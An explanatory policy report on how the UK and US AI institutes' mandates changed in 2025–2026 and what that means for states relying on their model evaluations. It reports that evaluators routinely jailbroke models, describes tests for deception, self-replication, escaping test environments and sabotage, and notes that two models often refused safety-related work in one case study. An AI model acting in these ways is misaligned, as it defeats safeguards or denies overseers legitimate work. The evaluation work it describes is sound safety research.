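# The 2025 mandate changes at the UK and US AI institutes and what they mean for states that rely on them

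## The two institutes and the states that relied on them, 2023–2024

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025; both names are shortened to AISI. The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Both bodies run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testing a model before its public release is called pre-deployment testing and depends on the developer granting access.

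Few other governments can do this work, because it takes specialists, a great deal of computing power, secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and the cooperation of a handful of companies. A government that lacks these but uses the British and American institutes' findings in its own decisions is a relying state. It has no say over either institute's mandate, which is what the institute's own government tells it to do through statute, order, ministerial statement or budget. Both mandates changed in 2025. How much a relying state lost depends partly on what the institutes did before then and on what their governments had promised to anyone abroad.

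### Why governments began testing models

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023. It had £100 million, and its brief was partly about adoption. The government told the UK Parliament that the taskforce's purpose was to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI". On 7 September 2023 ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, to mark its role in evaluating risk. In its first progress report, published that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

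The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to a House of Lords committee that the prime minister had announced a permanent AI Safety Institute on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). She said the government would publish the institute's functions and scope on 2 November, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) makes the longest case for government testing of AI models. Developers were already testing their own models, but they had no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers thought only governments could provide the very sensitive knowledge that national security tests need. They also admitted that they needed to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well.

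The original remit gave one body a wide range of risks to deal with, from discrimination to models that escape human control, and ministers included both safety and security from the start. Under "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities that help attackers as well as honest users, the government listed cybercrime, biological and chemical science, persuasion and "large-scale disinformation campaigns". Societal impacts included "biased outputs and reasoning, impacts on democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination". Work on system safety and security would test how well a model's safeguards withstood attack. Under loss of control, evaluators would test whether a model could "deceive human operators, autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene".

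The UK AI Safety Institute was not a regulator, was not responsible for release decisions, and did not designate any system as "safe" in its evaluations. Although it was described as "permanent", the government offered to repeat the 2024–25 funding of its predecessor, the taskforce, only until the end of the decade, and each year's funding depended on the institute showing a continuing need for it. Companies had promised the taskforce priority access, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. By February 2024, the institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing.

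The US centre originated in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 gave the commerce secretary 270 days to act through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST had to write guidelines for safe AI development and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to set out procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. A separate section required companies developing the largest models to report their red-team results to the federal government.

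Section 4.1 of the executive order names NIST but does not mention an institute. The Commerce Department added the institute that same week to "support the responsibilities" that the order had given the department, according to its *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The institute's mandate therefore rested on an executive order, which a later president can revoke.

In August 2024, NIST announced separate memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, each setting up a framework for the US institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, 2024). The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

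In a national security memorandum of October 2024, the U.S. government made the American institute its main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing. It gave the institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The listed risks were cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and autonomous behaviour, with nuclear risk left to the Energy Department. Voluntary testing was also to address, "as appropriate", discrimination and bias, privacy and freedom of expression. The American institute's formal remit in late 2024 was therefore nearly as broad as that of its British counterpart.

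### One evaluation, step by step

In autumn 2024 both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic gave them access for a limited period, and staff at each institute ran their own tests in four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, report that staff first ran draft evaluations on a "development set" of tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might be holding the model back, and adjusted the prompts and software before running the full set. Without this trial run, a clumsy test could make a model look weaker than it is, and ordinary users have far longer than the evaluators to learn how to get the most out of it.

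In many of the tasks the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The evaluators' program sent it a prompt with the task, the available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action. The program carried out that action in a sealed virtual environment, added the result to the record and sent the next prompt. This cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of time.

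The US centre found that the model solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The evaluators measured uncertainty by the standard error, SE = s / √N, where s is the standard deviation of the task scores and N is the number of tasks. If each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error here is about seven percentage points, so the 2.5-point gap is very weak evidence that either model is better at hacking.

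The UK institute tested the model on 47 challenges, including 32 private ones of its own. The model had a 36% success rate on "apprentice" level tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. In biology, the US centre found that the model performed well below human experts on most question sets but sometimes beat them when it had specialist software tools. The clearest result was that both institutes could get round the model's safeguards using known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US centre succeeded in most cases, and the UK institute found it could do so routinely.

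Both institutes then gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, but the decision to release remained with the company.

The technical report was published on 19 November, four weeks after the model went on the market. Publication was the only one of these steps that a third country could see. The UK institute withheld all its biology findings. The report also carried a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication that the model was safe or fit for release, and that a later version might perform differently. A minister in a third country could learn from the report that the safeguards were weak, but not in time to make any decision before the model reached her citizens.

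### What the agreements obliged anyone to do

The UK and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. Its official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), mostly lists things the two sides "intend to" do, including developing a shared approach to evaluations, exploring staff exchanges, and carrying out at least one joint test on a model that was already public. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so a confidentiality clause in a company's contract with one government could keep a result from the other.

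This wording did not require either side to give the other any results. The two institutes nevertheless went beyond the plan within seven months, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release. Their working relationship was evidently good, but it depended on the willingness of the people in charge. This matters to states that relied on the institutes, because nothing in the published terms would have kept the relationship going if those people had lost interest.

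Seven weeks after the memorandum, ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The statement expresses a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding. These steps "may include" sharing information about the capabilities, limitations and risks of models, "as appropriate". It also expresses a "shared ambition" to build an international network. The UK government's press release made a stronger claim, that the agreement "has committed nations to work together" to launch the network. The statement does not require any state to test anything, share a finding or warn another state.

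The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US in the chair. Its ten initial members differed slightly from the group that had endorsed the Seoul text, with Kenya added and Germany and Italy absent, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the members called themselves "technical organisations" and described the network as a forum.

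The firmest commitments made in San Francisco were financial. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text, including $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024). The members also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other qualities, but left open how to put that into practice. The US also announced a taskforce, made up entirely of American agencies, to test models for national security risks. Those agencies would therefore be the first to see results on weapons and cyberattacks, which are presumably the results other states would most like to see.

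### Forms of reliance

Reading published reports is the easiest way for a government to rely on a foreign institute. It requires no treaty, permission or AI specialists, but the government has to accept the evaluators' choices about what to test and when to publish.

A state with some technical staff can borrow the methods instead. The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in 2024 and announced a partnership with Canada's institute in the same period (UK AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024). This kind of borrowing survives a change in UK policy better than most, because nobody can take back code that others have copied. It does not provide access to unreleased models or the private test questions.

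Joint testing goes further, and Singapore is the clearest example. Between October and November 2024, its institute joined the British and American institutes in the network's first shared exercise, which tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had already made public. The testers used standard benchmarks for school-level mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages, knowing that models had probably already mastered some of them. NIST wrote that the aim was to learn how to run a test together "rather than to produce novel test results". One lesson was that small differences in method can shift the scores, so a state that borrows a foreign test may not get the same results from it.

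Confidential warnings would be the most valuable, because they can arrive before a model is released. In one documented case, in June 2024, the UK institute tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post on the release, quotes Anthropic's own account of this. Because Anthropic did not say how much access the British had, the post suspects it was shallow, and warns that shallow access can miss dangerous abilities that users later find. The worry applies to any warning system, because a state that receives no warning cannot tell whether there was nothing to find.

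Official commitments to third countries were limited. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government promised to share outcomes with countries "where advanced AI models will be deployed", where it could do so safely, securely and appropriately. In the narrower American memorandum of October 2024, the U.S. government told the centre to send its pre-release findings to the president's national security adviser, the developer and, as appropriate, other agencies, but did not list allies. Warnings may still have gone out privately, which would have left little public trace.

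Legal recognition would bind a state most closely. The state's law would treat a British or American evaluation as meeting one of its own requirements, much as aviation authorities accept each other's certificates. No case appears in the founding papers of the two bodies, the summary of the UK–US memorandum, the Seoul Statement or NIST's account of the San Francisco meeting. A country could still have done so, since a parliament can refer to a foreign test in its own statutes without seeking anyone's agreement. But there was little to recognise, because both bodies had taken care not to give the kind of verdict that an aircraft certificate contains.

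### What a relying state needs

Whichever form it chooses, a relying state needs four things from the body it relies on: coverage, disclosure, continuity and independence.

An institute's coverage, meaning the risks and models it tests, can shrink without any announcement. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 on biology, cyber, and software and AI development. These three domains did not include a separate safeguards assessment, which had produced the clearest finding on Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few weeks earlier.

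Disclosure concerns whether the results reach the public or foreign governments. For example, the British biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were withheld. There may have been excellent security reasons for this, but a state without its own biologists was still no better informed.

Continuity means testing with comparable methods, staff and funding each year, so that results can be compared over time. At the UK institute this was conditional, because ministers offered funding for the rest of the decade but kept the right to decide that the institute no longer needed it.

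Independence means that evaluators reach and release their findings without political direction. In 2023 the UK government wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", which covers independence from companies but not from ministers. The UK AI Safety Institute noted in its account of its approach to evaluations that it was part of a ministry. The US centre was closer still to political power. It was instructed to summarise its findings for the president at least once a year, but the instruction did not require it to publish them.

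## The US and UK refusal to sign the Paris declaration, February 2025

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Bletchley was limited to 100 people representing 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The French hosts wanted to talk more about investment and adoption than about risk. At the end of the summit, dozens of governments signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

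### What the statement contained

The statement, published in full by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), mentions safety in four of its six paragraphs. The second paragraph lists "safe" and "secure" among the qualities that the signatories want AI to have, along with being ethical and respecting human rights.

The declaration's third paragraph lists six priorities. One is to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and the others are access, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. Three practical measures follow: a platform for public-interest AI, joint work on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study the job market. None of these is a safety measure, although "audit" appears in the long list of things the platform will support.

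In the fourth paragraph, the signatories call for "a global reflection" on governance that covers safety alongside human rights law, gender equality, linguistic diversity, intellectual property and several other subjects. They also reaffirm a commitment made at the United Nations to start a global dialogue on AI governance and set up an international scientific panel.

The fifth paragraph deals most directly with safety. The signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, which is weaker than renewing them. They promise only to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue the work on transparency.

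The Paris statement does not mention evaluations, pre-deployment testing or the AI institutes. The Seoul Statement of Intent had at least listed sharing information about models as something its signatories might do. Signing in Paris gave states that rely on the institutes no claim to anyone's test results.

The declaration was not binding. EU member states approved the Union's endorsement on 6 February as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). A week before the summit, Rojas (2025) reported that the organisers planned no binding mechanism "for now".

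Negotiators had settled the wording on safety before the leaders arrived. The draft of 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same safety paragraph as the final version. The main change was to the governance paragraph. In the draft, the participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final text they only took note of discussions elsewhere.

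### Who signed

The French presidency's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Canadian government published the same list.

Other sources gave different totals, partly because some counted countries and others counted signatories. CSIS gave 61 "countries and regional blocs". Climate Action, an events and media organisation, counted 61 countries plus the two unions, which makes 63, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64. The list was probably still growing, since Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported 60 signatories "so far".

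The French presidency published a second list the same day, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It has 73 entries and looks like an earlier version, because Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing. It also includes 13 organisations absent from the 60-name list, among them the OECD, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face.

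The US and UK were the only founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that did not sign the declaration. The other eight members signed, as did China. The US and UK institutes had jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release.

### The American refusal

Reuters reported at the time that the US did not immediately explain why it had not signed. Its position has to be inferred from the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February and from later reporting.

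Vance began by telling the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (quoted by Reuters), which had been the subject of the earlier summits. He had come to talk about AI opportunity. The future of AI, he said, is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off", and asked for more of a "deregulatory flavor" at the conference (The Hill, *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*).

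Vance's main target was European law. According to CSIS, he criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, for pushing American companies towards censorship, and its data protection regulation for burdening small firms. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the speech similarly. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of "risk-averse" European regulation.

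The speech's complaint about excessive regulation does not fully explain the refusal, because the Paris statement did not regulate anything. CSIS reports that the Americans objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, but it fits the statement better, since all of those are in the text.

President Donald Trump had already repealed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January, as The Hill noted. The repeal mattered more for testing than the refusal to sign did, because the US centre's mandate was based on that order. The centre was still open when Vance spoke.

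Four days before Vance spoke in Paris, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the delegation would not include technical staff from the US centre. The story relied on three anonymous sources, two close to the planning and one briefed on it. The two close to the planning said the administration had cancelled the trips of officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including the centre's representatives. The White House science office confirmed that two of its own people, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, would attend. The centre and the two departments did not immediately comment.

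The Reuters report is credible but describes plans, and neither CSIS's nor the BBC's account of the summit confirms who attended. The reported cancellation also covered two whole departments, so it does not prove that the White House singled out the testers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its second meeting at the summit, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which attended. The department named the US and the UK as members of the network but did not say which members took part. If the Reuters report was right, the cancellation still kept the Americans who ran the tests from attending that meeting in person, less than three months after the US had chaired the network's first.

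### The British refusal

A spokesperson said the UK government "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but felt that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* has the full reply. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity. Sustainability was reportedly among the subjects that put the Americans off, so the two governments probably had different reasons for refusing. CSIS also concluded that their reasons were "very different".

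After the British government explained its refusal, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, thought the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal. It was worried about the industry's energy needs and wanted to keep "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

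Many people suspected that Britain refused to sign because of the US. The summit took place as Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC reported that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with Washington while moving closer to the EU. Downing Street denied that it had followed the Americans, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest", and no public document establishes whether it had.

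The UK government's description of the text was accurate. The phrase "national security" does not appear in the statement, and a footnote in the French presidency's version limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only". The governance paragraph is also vague. But these are weak grounds for refusing to sign. According to the same footnote, the earlier summits had the same limit. Britain hosted the first and, in Seoul, endorsed a statement of intent that was hardly more specific about what anyone would do. A government that agrees with much of a non-binding text can usually sign it and say what is missing, as Italy did within the EU when it reserved its position on the public-interest AI platform.

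### Early warning or a quarrel over wording

Neither refusal ended a testing agreement or withdrew an evaluation, so states that relied on the institutes could still read the same reports after the summit. The two governments' April 2024 memorandum and the US centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the Paris statement. Both countries remained members of the network.

Such a state could nevertheless reasonably have taken the refusals as a warning, because almost everything it received from the two institutes depended on goodwill. Signing the Paris statement would have required almost nothing of either government. Governments that decline an easy gesture of cooperation may be less willing to make a harder one, such as sharing a sensitive finding about a model made by one of their own companies. Events around the summit also supported this reading. Three days after it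 closed, the UK removed "safety" from its institute's name, which CSIS and Fortune (2025) both mentioned alongside the summit. CSIS also heard widespread rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon do the same, and it did so in June.

The opposite case also starts from the fact that the declaration was not binding. If signing has no practical consequences, a government can object only to the wording, and the wording that reportedly bothered the Americans was about diversity, the environment and multilateral bodies. Some of the people most worried about AI risk also disliked the declaration. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". A government could therefore refuse to sign whether it wanted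 more safety work, less of it, or the same amount.

On balance, the second reading explains the refusals better, but it offers little reassurance about the US. Vance's speech and the repeal of the 2023 order would have been just as worrying if he had signed the statement, because both bore directly on continuity. The president had removed the basis of the centre's mandate, and Vance had told a room of foreign leaders that he had not come to talk about safety.

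British ministers, by contrast, complained that the declaration contained too little about national security, so they were unlikely to cut tests for cyberattacks and weapons. States that relied on the UK institute had more reason to wonder about its other tests, such as those for bias and disinformation, which ministers had not mentioned. They could have asked both institutes in February 2025 which tests would continue.

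### The New Delhi declaration of 2026

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time both countries endorsed the declaration. PTI's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) named them among the first 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations (The National, 2026). The list later grew to 89 names, including the UK and the US, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), and to 91 according to Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal.

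The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. In the nearest section, "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary and non-binding collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can use and adapt.

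The commons was the part of the Paris declaration closest to testing, and it could be of some use to a state that relies on the institutes. A government with a few technical staff could take benchmarks from it, much as it can already use the UK institute's Inspect software. But the declaration does not commit Britain or America to publish or share any evaluations.

The declaration's wording may explain why the US could endorse it. The text does not mention diversity, human rights or global governance, treats energy mainly as a question of efficiency, and repeatedly describes its own initiatives as voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration had been widely expected on Friday 20 February but came out late on Saturday. The US endorsed it even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, had said on the Friday that the US "totally" rejected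 global governance of AI (AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

American policy had not softened in the year between the Paris and Delhi summits. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled with approval that Vance had used Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He also urged other countries to build their own AI on American technology, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). A country that took this advice would have more reason to want to know how American models performed in testing, but the declaration gave it no new way to find out.

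## The UK renaming and the institute's work since

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would study fewer risks and have a new team working with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle promised that its work "won't change". He was mostly right about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the institute has continued to test and write about. The remit no longer includes bias, although the institute seems to have published little about it before the renaming.

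### What Kyle added, dropped and kept

According to the UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Jackson (2025) pointed out in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* that ministers in 2023 had wanted it to explore everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

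The main addition was the criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, which the government was already legislating against. The press release also announced partnerships with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the defence ministry's research arm), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. At least one of these partnerships was already running. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute's scientists were collaborating closely with the defence laboratory on dual-use science.

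The press release did not mention loss of control, and Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be working on it. Kyle corrected that impression in his letter ten days later. He cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

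Kyle was less consistent about bias. The press release presented its exclusion as making the institute's focus clearer than before, but in *AI Security Institute*, his written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) claimed that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that its focus had been on security from the start. The founding paper lists discrimination and biased outputs among the things to test, which contradicts both men. Their case is stronger if they were referring to how the institute had spent its time.

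| Risk | 2023 remit | Documents of February 2025 | Published work up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Listed | Tests of general models and of specialised biology models |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Frequent evaluations, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime listed | New team with the Home Office | A test method for fraud and cybercrime; an account of its work on abuse images |
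| Loss of control | Listed | Missing from the press release, present in Kyle's letter | Tests for sabotage and self-replication; research grants |
| Persuasion and disinformation | Listed | Not mentioned | Large studies of persuasion and of voters |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Excluded as a focus and left to the ministry | No study announced on the institute's blog up to late October 2026 |

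The government also changed how it described the countries it would share its work with. In 2023 it promised to share outcomes, where it safely could, with countries where advanced models would be deployed, which is nearly every country. Kyle's statement promised to share the research "with our allies". He did not say who counted as an ally, and he may not have meant to exclude anyone, but a state outside Britain's alliances that relies on the institute could depend less on his promise than on the 2023 one.

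The agreement with Anthropic, announced in the same press release, covered the use of AI in public services and scientific research, not testing. The government's Sovereign AI unit had negotiated it. Amodei said Anthropic would keep working closely with the institute on evaluations, but the press release describes no duty to do so. Kyle was now responsible for a partnership with Anthropic and for the institute that tests its models. That is a potential conflict of interest, and the institute's later findings about Anthropic's models are the best evidence on whether it mattered.

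### Research since the renaming

AISI's most general publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The institute's parent ministry, DSIT, summarised the results in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. They completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. In biology and chemistry they outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge.

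According to the report, the institute's staff also found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works against a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had until then shared its results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies". The ministry said the Trends Report would become a regular publication. Such a summary helps a foreign government plan, but it comes too late to inform a decision about any one model.

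It can also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The institute measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need, and tracks the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Doubling every eight months multiplies that length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. A ministry that used the November estimate to plan for 2026 would have expected less than half the growth implied by the February one.

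The institute acknowledges that these estimates are uncertain. Its suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and by May 2026 the two newest models were solving nearly all of them. To keep the results comparable over time, the testers also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. Because of this limit, the estimates understate what the models can do.

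The institute also continued and increased its spending on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The fund began with over £15 million, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and its backers included Canada's institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and its first 60 projects had been chosen, according to AISI's blog. The total includes money from partners, so it does not measure British spending alone.

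The institute's own staff tested models for similar problems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues set up four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to take part in safety-related work. Other teams at the institute published tests of whether models can copy themselves or break out of the closed environments used to evaluate them.

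Kyle's instruction to test models from anywhere also led the institute to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the institute reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in its 2025 tests. This work should be especially useful to many states that rely on the institute, because their citizens and companies can run open-weight models without asking a developer, and no developer can withdraw a downloaded copy.

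The institute has also published work on the criminal misuse team's subjects. In December 2025 it described its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and in early 2026 it published a method for measuring how much text-based models help with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

### Bias, persuasion and other social harms

The institute continued to do some research on social harms after the renaming. The "Human Influence" category on its blog had one post in the year before the renaming and four between the renaming and October 2026. The later posts cover voters' use of chatbots, persuasion, whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The persuasion study appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. A separate pilot study measured how much AI increased workers' productivity.

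The Trends Report also has a section on societal impacts, including emotional dependence on AI. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, larger models are more persuasive, and further training can make them more so, but the same methods tend to make them less accurate. In real-world use, however, chatbots may not spread belief in misinformation any more than people's own internet searches do. Given this section, Fortune's claim on the day of the renaming that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" was wrong, or at least premature.

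By contrast, no title on the institute's blog between February 2025 and late October 2026, or in the year before that, announces a study of bias or discrimination, though titles are a rough guide and miss work inside longer papers. Meyer reports that the institute's earlier call for grant applications covered societal bias, so it had at least encouraged outside research on the subject. The institute most likely ended a small amount of work on bias and dropped a large commitment to the subject.

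Kyle answered that work on bias was being done elsewhere in his ministry. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce bias, and the ministry's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. Neither he nor the press release described these programmes as testing frontier models, and neither programme had the institute's access to models before release. Responsibility for bias had nominally moved to them, but it is not clear that the testing promised in the 2023 remit moved too.

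### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express. In 2024, the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared four weeks after that model went on sale.

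AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of exercise the testers used. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

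The second exercise was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. The institute's range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

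Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. The standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 15% or 45%. The average number of steps is more informative because it also reflects how far the failed attempts got.

The institute's caveats matter more than the statistics. The range had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems.

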